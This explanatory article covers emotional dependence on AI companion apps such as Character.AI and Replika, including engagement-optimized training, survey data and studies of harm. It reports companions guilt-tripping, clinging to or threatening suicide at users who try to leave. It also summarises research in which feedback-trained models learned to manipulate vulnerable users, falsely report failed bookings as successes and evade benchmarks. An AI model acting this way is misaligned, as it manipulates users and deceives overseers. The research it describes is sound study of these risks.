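# Safeguards against emotional dependence in AI companion apps: Character.AI, Replika and similar services

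## What companion apps are and what dependence on them means

An AI companion app is built and marketed for a continuing personal relationship, or for roleplay, with a simulated character. Users pick or design a friend, a partner or a fictional hero and talk to it, mostly by text, for as long as they like. Character.AI and Replika are the best known. The companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they need users to come back, and users come back partly because they grow attached. For some users, the attachment becomes hard to control or takes time away from sleep, work and other people.

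Since 2023, companies and lawmakers have responded with safeguards. Apps now show crisis messages and time notices, filter some content, and use age assurance (estimating or verifying a user's age, by methods ranging from predictions based on behaviour to checks of identity documents). Character.AI went furthest and ended open-ended chat for minors, meaning unscripted conversation with a character that has no fixed task or end. It is unclear how well these safeguards work, and whether a company can discourage dependence and still make money from companionship.

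Companion apps differ from general assistants such as ChatGPT mostly in design and marketing, since both run on the same kind of language model. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) describes AI companions as chatbots that hold personal, two-way conversations, that users customise into partner-like avatars, and that companies market for friendship, emotional support and romance. ChatGPT opens with an empty box for the user's request, while a companion app opens with a character's name and face, often with a greeting written in character. Michael Robb, a researcher at the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, says typical uses include chatting about the day, talking through feelings and roleplaying with characters from a favourite show. Many people also do these things with ChatGPT, which makes it hard for researchers to count companion users.

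### The main apps

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in 2022. Users create and publish characters and talk to those made by others, including versions of celebrities and fictional figures. They can talk to characters by text, voice message or call, and in group chats, according to *Character.AI*, a guide page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Basic chat is free, and a subscription adds faster replies and extra features. Since 25 November 2025, users under 18 have not been able to have open-ended chats, though they can still make videos and stories with the characters. The owner, the Californian company Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

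Replika is older and has a more intimate design. The software company Luka launched it in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument", in Vidler and Middleweek's phrase, to a dead friend of Eugenia Kuyda, the co-founder and former chief executive. The user creates a single companion instead of browsing a library, names it, dresses its avatar and talks to it over months or years. Ordinary text chat is free, and a subscription adds romantic relationship settings and voice calls.

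Chai resembles Character.AI. It is a phone app with a feed of characters written by users, and it comes from Chai Research, a start-up founded by William Beauchamp. Chatting is free up to a message limit and then requires a subscription. Vidler and Middleweek put Chai and Character.AI at 10 million downloads each on Google's app store. Nomi is closer to Replika. Alex Cardinell's company Glimpse AI released it in 2023 and markets it largely on its long-term memory. It has a limited free version and a paid one. Talkie belongs to MiniMax, a Shanghai company that also trains its own language models. Users chat with characters and collect illustrated cards of them, and the app makes money from advertising and in-app purchases.

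### How an app produces a reply

Suppose a user types that work was awful again. The app first assembles a long text for the language model. The text begins with a character description, which may be a few lines or several pages long and covers the character's name, temperament, manner of speaking and relationship to the user. Stored memories come next, such as the user's job, the dog's name and last week's quarrel with a manager, followed by the recent conversation and then the new message. The model generates the reply by continuing this text, one fragment of a word at a time.

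The model typically keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the app has to save whatever the companion appears to remember and insert it again. If the app drops a note, or the conversation outgrows the space available, the companion loses that information. These lapses bother users. Vidler and Middleweek collected 14,081 posts and comments from Replika's Reddit forum, all from before 2021 and selected with terms for errors and for intimacy, and "forgot" was among the ten most frequent of those terms. They argue that the bond depends in large part on the companion's familiarity with a user's routine and history.

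Memory also adds to the inference cost (the computing cost of generating replies), because the model has to process the description, the notes and the history for every reply. This cost grows with the amount of conversation, so a devoted user who pays nothing is expensive to serve.

The language model usually works alongside a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages, for example as self-harm or sexual content. An app can run the classifier on the user's message, on the reply before it appears, or on both, and then block the reply, generate a new one or show a crisis line instead. Classifiers are much better suited to dangers visible in a single message than to dependence, which builds over weeks from messages that are harmless on their own and break no content rule, such as a character asking the user to stay a little longer.

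Training strongly affects whether the character asks that at all. A language model first learns from general text, then goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves towards users. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names reinforcement learning as one of the most important post-training techniques. The developer rewards the model for good outputs, and the model shifts towards producing more of them. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right but has no such check for a comforting remark, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. It learns from examples of people's preferences, such as which of two replies they preferred or which replies users rated highly. The developer can then train the language model towards high scores, or have the app generate several replies and send only the one that scores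 highest.

According to Vidler and Middleweek, after 2021 Replika used the language model GPT-3 and ranked responses based on users' up-votes. An up-vote records that a user liked a reply in the moment, but the reply may not have been good for them. A developer could instead score replies for boundary-keeping, meaning that the companion stays warm but states its limits, accepts a goodbye or supports the user's other relationships. Dependence-reducing training is post-training that rewards such replies and penalises those that encourage exclusive or compulsive reliance.

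### How many people use companions

Survey estimates of AI companion use range from 3% to 77%, mostly because the questions are worded differently. With narrower questions, the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked adults about Character.AI by name and, separately, about using any chatbot for companionship. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked teenagers about casual conversation and emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven social or personal purposes, one of which was amusement. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) asked whether people had ever used "AI companion apps".

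In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of young people, Common Sense Media told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could count as a companion if they used it as one. Its newer survey, summarised in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), combined chatbots and companions in one question. Gallup asked young people in 16 countries whether they used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

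| Survey | Date and sample | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Gault | Published November 2026; about 16,000 people aged 15–22, 16 countries | AI as a companion | 33% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published October 2026; 1,211 Americans aged 9–17 | Any AI chatbot or companion in free time (teens) | 77% ever, 47% at least weekly |
| Pew Research Center | September–October 2025; 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Chatbots for casual conversation; for emotional support or advice | 16%; 12% |
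| Common Sense Media | Published July 2025; 1,060 Americans aged 13–17 | AI companions, including general chatbots in that role | 72% ever, 52% at least a few times a month |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026; 5,119 US adults | Character.AI; any chatbot for companionship; for emotional support or advice | 3%; 4%; 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026; US adult internet users | Any of seven social or personal purposes in the past six months | 27% |
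| Verasight | May 2026; 1,000 US adults | "AI companion apps" | 35% ever, 8% frequently |

The Elon and Pew figures for adults are close when they cover similar uses. Of the 27% in the Elon survey, only 8% had used Character.AI, or about 2% of online adults, compared with Pew's 3%. A fifth of that 27% had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, compared with Pew's 4% for companionship. Verasight's 35% is much higher. Companion apps other than Character.AI can hardly account for a tenfold difference, and many respondents probably had ordinary chatbots in mind.

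It is less clear how many teenagers use companion apps, because none of these surveys measures that use separately. Common Sense's looser definition explains some of the gap between its 72% and Pew's 16%, but perhaps not all of it. Both surveys also predate Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. Among adults, Pew Research Center found that 7% of those under 30 use Character.AI, compared with 1% of those over 50.

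In the Elon survey, 83% of the people who use AI in these personal ways use ChatGPT. A safeguard that applies only to companion apps therefore misses most of the people who confide in AI, though it does cover the products whose makers set out to sell a relationship.

### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Companies routinely measure engagement (such as minutes per day, messages per session or return visits) and retention (the share of users still active after a given period). These metrics track how much people use an app, but not whether they could stop. Heavy use may involve no attachment. For example, a student might spend a whole weekend writing a fantasy saga with a Character.AI character, then drop it on Monday because term has started.

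Attachment is an emotional bond with the companion, and it can be harmless or helpful. One respondent to a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center said that after a day's work the AI is "a comforting companion" at bedtime. Among respondents who used AI for personal purposes, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it.

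Emotional dependence is attachment that the user struggles to control or that displaces other relationships, sleep, work or care. For example, a man might twice resolve to stop talking to his Replika after midnight, fail both times, and begin turning down invitations so he can be home with it. He may spend fewer hours on the app than someone who isn't dependent on it.

Real cases can be harder to classify. Another respondent in the Elon survey, isolated by poor health, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." This reliance is dependence in the sense above only if the AI has taken the place of people who would otherwise be there, which we can't tell from a single answer.

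Researchers try to measure the difference with questionnaires about loss of control, distress when use stops, and whether use displaces other relationships. Many of these questionnaires draw on research on behavioural addiction, particularly the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a need for increasing use, withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, for instance, has one item for each, and respondents rate how often it applied to them over the past year.

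Large surveys of AI use have so far asked cruder questions. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, asked how hard it would be to go a month without AI. Twenty per cent of AI users, and 42% of daily users, answered "very" or "somewhat" hard. But the survey covered every kind of AI, including search summaries, and 16% of those who use AI for homework had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, so the answers don't distinguish children who rely on AI for schoolwork from those who would miss a companion. The report also cites an earlier study of technology in general, in which 18% of 11- to 17-year-olds often felt restless, frustrated or irritated when they could not get online or check their phones. That is closer to a measure of withdrawal, but it isn't specific to companions either.

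Displacement is the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing what the person would otherwise have done. Surveys measure preferences and rough comparisons instead. In the Elon survey, 11% preferred talking with AI to talking with friends or family, and 59% preferred friends and family. *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that 80% of teenage companion users in the Common Sense survey spend more time with real friends than with the AI. That is somewhat reassuring, but a teenager who used to see friends every day and now sees them twice a week could still be in the 80%.

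Addiction scales are also hard to apply to companion apps because a companion is supposed to be a relationship. People in love think about their partner constantly, feel better in their company and suffer when they are apart, so a happily attached user could score high on preoccupation, mood and withdrawal. The items on failed attempts to cut down and on damage to the rest of life are the main way to distinguish dependence from happy attachment, and a survey that omits them will count many contented users as dependent.

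## How training and app design build attachment

An app's logs already record engagement, so a company can train a model on it very cheaply. Training against dependence would require a measure that the logs don't contain. The best-documented case of training for engagement comes from Chai Research, whose engineers published their method, data and live test results in 2023.

### Training replies to keep people talking

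*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chai team tried to get more new users to keep using its app. The team started with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so the team used what users did next to label how engaging each reply was.

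Suppose a conversation contains T replies from the chatbot. Reply number i gets the label

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ T − K, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, every reply except the last counts as engaging. The label is the same whether the user stopped because they got bored or because they went to bed.

The team trained a reward model on millions of these labelled replies. It was a version of GPT-2, a much smaller language model, and it estimated how likely a reply was to earn the label 1:

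R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far).

The app generates N candidate replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score:

r* = argmax R(rⱼ), for j = 1, …, N.

This method is called best-of-N selection, and Irvine and colleagues mostly used N = 4. Raising N to 16 lengthened conversations by another 14%, but each doubling of N also doubles the compute needed for inference, and one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

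To test the method, the team randomly assigned new users to the plain chatbot or to the same chatbot with one of three reward models, and followed them for thirty days. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue chatting. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than press the button that generates a new one. The third predicted both together.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
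|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10 newcomers in 100 would otherwise have still been active after a month, a 30% gain makes it 13. In shorter tests with more training data, conversations grew by up to 51%. (The abstract gives "up to 70%", which is more than the tables show.)

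The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Users came back more when the app avoided replies they would have rejected, which suggests that part of the gain came from better replies. The experiment is good evidence about retention but very weak evidence about dependence, because Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the users who stayed were happier, lonelier or trying to cut down.

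Chai's method filtered replies just before they were sent. Meta has since gone further by training the language model itself to be more engaging, for the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of this model. Annotators compare two replies and choose the more engaging one, and a reward model learns from their choices. Other models predict users' behaviour, including whether a user will write again within ten minutes. Meta generates several replies to messages from real conversations and trains the language model on the highest-scoring ones, then applies reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on annotators' choices.

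After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared eight new versions with their predecessors in week-long live tests, and seven of them raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly, the share of users active on a given day) and 19.4% in depth (how much the active users used it). The exception was version 12, which reduced depth by 2.9% even though the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. Training had fitted the language model to the reward model's scores more than to users' preferences, and one symptom was a surge of emojis. Meta now aims for new versions to win less than 65% of these comparisons.

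So Meta limits how hard it optimises, but this particular limit exists to protect engagement. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list for monitoring replies include length, emojis, needless refusals and preachy tone, but not dependence.

Whether training on users' reactions produces a model that tries to prolong conversations largely depends on which reaction the developer rewards. Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the general Meta AI chatbot partly on heart reactions, after finding that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, with the biggest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But people often leave a heart as they sign off, and the model learned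 to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, the model asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Saying goodbye would have lowered the model's score if Meta had rewarded it for keeping conversations going instead.

Character.AI and Replika have published much less, and Nie and colleagues call the methods of both "opaque". According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a software vendor's collection of case studies, Character.AI built its own models and controlled every stage of training until Google licensed its research and hired 32 of its researchers. ZenML also reports that Character.AI adopted one change to its models' architecture after finding that it did not significantly hurt engagement. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, a conference directory, describes the company's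 Kaiju models as designed for "engaging conversation" and efficient serving. These accounts show that engagement was a goal, but not which user signals, if any, went into a reward model. For Replika, the main public evidence about training signals is the older ranking by up-votes that Vidler and Middleweek describe, and it is unclear whether Luka still uses it.

### Models that manipulate only some users

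A rise in average engagement or approval can come from a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to identify such users and treat them differently.

The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users. Another language model supplied the users' thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then collected new conversations. In the setting closest to companionship, a user told a therapist-like chatbot about a temptation, such as returning to drug use. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but the "gameable" ones rewarded encouragement to give in.

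Each user came with a short background text, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users and to advise everyone else properly. The result also held when the background text did not call anyone gullible.

This pattern is hard to catch with ordinary testing. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful replies. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In a travel-booking task, however, the chatbot trained on filtered data learned to talk users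 out of booking at all, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

Such a model would have more information about its users in a companion app. The cue in the experiment was a few lines of background, while a companion app routinely adds months of stored memories to the prompt, and these may well reveal that a user is lonely or easily persuaded.

Still, Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce manipulation, but did not observe this in a commercial product. All their users were simulated, and the researchers chose feedback rules that rewarded manipulation. They found similar harmful behaviour when they trained Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. No other team appears to have published a replication. The closest evidence from real people that Williams and colleagues cite is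 a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human evaluators' approval learned to mislead the evaluators about whether answers were correct.

### Memory, messages, rewards and care

Much of what builds attachment sits outside the language model, in the screens and notifications around the chat. The most detailed count comes from Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, who examined Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky in November 2025. These were the five most widely used apps, from a list of more than 130, that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character heavily. (Character.AI was not among them.)

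A researcher followed a script on each app in three rounds: signing up, using the free features, then buying in-app currency and a subscription and cancelling the subscription. The script included returning after 4 and 25 hours away to see what had arrived. Two researchers then separately annotated recordings of the second and third rounds. They looked mainly for dark patterns, which are designs that steer choices or information to benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

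The team found 87 dark patterns in how the apps presented information and 100 in how they presented choices. Over half of those 100 made one option more prominent than another, for instance with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Another 89 dark patterns fitted neither category, and the annotators disagreed about 12% of those. The team also recorded 171 cases of anthropomorphism, where the app presented the character as a living being.

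| App | Dark patterns in information | Dark patterns in choices | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 |

The individual designs are more informative than the ranking, which deserves little weight. An app with more screens gives annotators more to mark, and the researchers saw only what a new user sees in the first days.

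Memory is one design feature that can build attachment. Paradot tells the user that the character is forming memories, but shows an offer to upgrade when the user taps to see them. Replika's companion keeps a diary of what it supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem to steer the user towards more personal disclosures. Character.AI introduced a different kind of memory, Lorebook, in beta in 2026. It lets creators attach a fictional world's history and places to a character, and AI Engineer says this knowledge can carry across chats.

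Unprompted messages bring users back between conversations. Linky sent the researchers large numbers of them without making clear which came from AI characters and which from other users. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for turning on notifications. All five apps nudge people to return regularly, sometimes by having the character express worry about their absence.

Other designs come from mobile games. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for the first visit of each day. All three also have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". A user who wants more closeness therefore has a reason to keep earning progress even on days when they have nothing to talk about. Linky also has leaderboards, slot-machine games and random draws for cards of varying rarity.

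The apps also make money from closeness. Replika places the companion's avatar behind the subscription offer, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription page, so users who collect it probably see the subscription offer every day. These designs make it harder for users to separate paying for software from doing something nice for a partner.

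The character's apparent needs work in a similar way. Of the 171 cases of anthropomorphism, 36% implied that the character had inner states such as emotions and desires. Characters spoke of a bond with the user very soon after meeting, and Rauh and colleagues argue that this simulated attachment gives them a pretext for acting hurt when the user wants to leave. When the researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" The team sent only one such message per app, so these examples don't show how often characters respond this way.

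Interviews with long-term users cover some of what a short audit misses. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Interviews lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could read some of the companions' messages as well as hear participants describe them.

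They sorted the behaviour into three groups. Companions manufactured intimacy by raising the emotional intensity and closely matching the user's point of view. They fostered co-dependency by asking for care, presenting themselves as always available and coaxing the user to continue. They also crossed boundaries by sending unwanted sexual messages, making coercive statements and provoking arguments. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call interfaces that exploit the impulse to look after a relationship "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns".

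A request for care makes the user feel obliged as well as pleased. Someone who believes a partner will suffer if they leave has a reason to stay even when the conversation has become unpleasant. We can't tell from the interviews how common this is. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had already posted about their relationships, so the sample probably favours intense experiences.

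### When the user says goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 common farewell expressions and found them in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in the other two sets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest did.

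They then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They ran 200 conversations on each app, using a new account or a fresh chat each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

Two people classified the replies. They counted a reply as emotionally manipulative if it did any of six things:

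- suggested that the user was leaving too soon
- hinted at something the user would miss
- claimed that the companion would be hurt
- pressed the user to answer a question
- ignored the goodbye
- described physically holding the user back

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The widely quoted average of 37.4% covers these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon.

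To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then chose one of three goodbyes and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on replies from the apps. Participants could then leave at once using an "End Conversation" button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

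| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further words | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Hint of "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Holding the user by the arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Complaint about leaving early | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies increased all three measures. The paper's headline finding is that the tactics raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, but that ratio is large partly because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. The most effective reply added three or four short messages and less than a minute and a half of chat. That is a small effect for one evening, though an app can repeat the tactic at every goodbye.

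Ratings collected afterwards indicated that curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and that anger explained some of the extra messages and words in all five groups. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. Participants repeated that they intended to leave in 75% of these conversations and were polite about it in 43%. One person offered to come back after eight that evening, just after the companion had "grabbed" them.

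In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, so it does not seem to need an established bond. It could work differently on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, and guilt in particular might matter more for them. The participants were also paid adults who said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and a teenager trying to get to sleep may respond differently. In a last experiment, people only read an exchange. Needy and coercive replies raised their stated intention to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people chatting longest, did not.

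De Freitas and colleagues do not know where the manipulative replies come from. Training for engagement is an obvious possible cause, but Chai, whose engagement training is the best documented, produced them least often of the five apps that produced any. Its methods may have changed between 2023 and the audit. Developers may also write instructions that encourage such replies, or the model may be imitating clingy lovers in fiction. On apps with user-made characters, the character description could be enough, since a companion written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when the user goes to bed.

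## What studies have found about dependence, harm and benefit

A design that prolongs conversations does not necessarily leave users worse off. Researchers have studied whether users become lonelier, unhappier or dependent by surveying them, reading their chats and, in a few trials, assigning people to use a companion or to give up AI for a while. Surveys mostly link companionship with chatbots to lower well-being. Trials of companions have found relief right after a chat, but little change over several weeks.

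### Surveys of people who already use companions

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated chat histories containing almost 465,000 messages.

The team measured companionship in three ways and got very different results. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of participants chose companionship, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were probably fiction, since a love scene in a roleplay can look like a relationship.

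Participants also rated six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, using them for companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures. Intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, so heavy use alone is a poor sign of harm.

The link was strongest among people who used chatbots intensively or told them a lot about themselves. For those who gave companionship as their main reason, the fitted model puts the difference in well-being from other users at

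d = −0.40 − 0.31z,

where z is the person's intensity of use, in standard deviations above or below the average. At one standard deviation above average, the difference is −0.71 in the paper's standardised units. At one below, it is only −0.09. The equivalent figures for self-disclosure are −0.66 for people who disclose a lot and +0.10 for those who disclose little.

These estimates come from only about 130 people, and neither pattern was clear when the team identified companionship from participants' descriptions instead. The intensity scale also includes questions about emotional connection, so it partly measures attachment.

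People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that having few friends mattered less for the well-being of people who used chatbots this way, as would be expected if chatbots made up for missing friends.

But a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether companions lower well-being. Suppose a woman loses most of her friends in a divorce and installs Character.AI for company. The survey would record an unhappy person who uses a chatbot for companionship, even if the chatbot had made her feel better. Adjusting for age, gender and relationship status doesn't solve this, because the researchers don't know how she felt before she installed the app. Three of the six well-being statements are about loneliness, support and belonging, so people who seek a companion because they are lonely will tend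 to start with low scores.

The best-known evidence of benefit has a similar weakness. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even some of them are right, that is a major benefit. But a survey of current users misses people who left because the app did nothing for them or made things worse. Suicidal thoughts can also pass without help from an app, and the survey had no comparison group to show how often. The respondents were lonelier than the average student, so they don't represent students in general.

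### Following users for a year

Surveying the same people more than once can help establish the order in which changes happen. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and they later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them.

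Initial use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and current use. Current use did. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. To estimate how much of the link runs through in-person contact, the team multiplied two coefficients: the one between chatbot use and contact, and the one between contact and well-being. For intensity of use this gives

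−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

so a user one standard deviation more engaged would have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route. That is a very small effect.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that chatbots displace human contact. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and well-being. The result is equally consistent with people turning to Character.AI after losing in-person contact, for example because their friends moved away during the year.

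The second survey also lost 63% of the original participants, largely because many had left the platform that recruited them. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. The team corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot fully make up for the missing answers.

### Signs of dependence in chats and posts

Well-being scores don't measure dependence, so Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for it in what users typed. They define overreliance as emotional reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy, which is close to the definition of emotional dependence given earlier. They drew on previous research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm that can arise from a user's relationship with the AI.

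The researchers applied both lists to 114 transcripts that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out transcripts that were purely roleplay. Three to five people labelled each transcript, and the researchers kept a label only if most of those people agreed. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63% of transcripts and at least one harm in 10.5%.

The 63% is less alarming than it sounds, because the commonest behaviours are mild. The table gives eight of the 14.

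| Behaviour | Times found | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 |
| Letting it decide emotional questions | 87 | 13 |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 16 | 5 |
| Not needing to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

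The first two made up 62% of everything the team labelled, and both are common in harmless attachment. The behaviours closest to displacement or loss of control were rare. Five transcripts contained 61% of the labelled messages, so most of the behaviour came from a few users.

Transcripts probably miss a good deal of dependence, though. A user who cancels dinner with friends to talk to a Replika may never mention it in the chat. Many of the donated chat histories were also far too short to show a habit forming. Among those with dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day.

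The harms are hard to interpret too. Nguyen and colleagues count dependency and attachment as harms, so some of the overlap between overreliance and harm follows from the definitions. One user in the harm group told a companion that it had helped keep them alive, and also felt guilty about not spending enough time with it.

The team also tested whether openly available language models could detect the behaviours automatically. In test sets where one message in five showed the behaviour, at least one configuration performed well for 12 of the 14. Every configuration missed all six examples of the other two, compulsive return and not needing to talk to others. With so few examples, the test provides little evidence about whether better detectors are possible, but an app that relied on these ones would miss some of the clearest signs of dependence.

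Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' public Reddit posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They filtered 895,600 posts from 260 communities by keyword, then used a language model to pick out those that a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of teachers and exams. They grouped 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into 53 topics.

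The posts describe companions as a source of comfort and a way to explore identity and rehearse difficult conversations. They also describe attachment that had become a problem, companions replacing friends, and trouble at school. Users who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation or grief.

These posts show what some young people experience but can't show how common it is. The keyword search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the instructions for extracting quotations prioritised dependence and difficulty stopping. People who are content with a companion also have less reason to post about it. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of those it labelled as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The researchers never verified anyone's age.

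### Experiments on short-term loneliness

Lonely people may seek out companions, which makes it hard to tell how companions affect loneliness. Experiments can address this problem by randomly assigning who uses one. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned adults at random to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The companion was Jessie, a cheerful chatbot the team built on GPT-3. One group thought Jessie was human.

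| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger, but the groups were too small to establish that the two are equally good. A paid stranger is also much easier to match than a friend. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question, but the results held when they included them.

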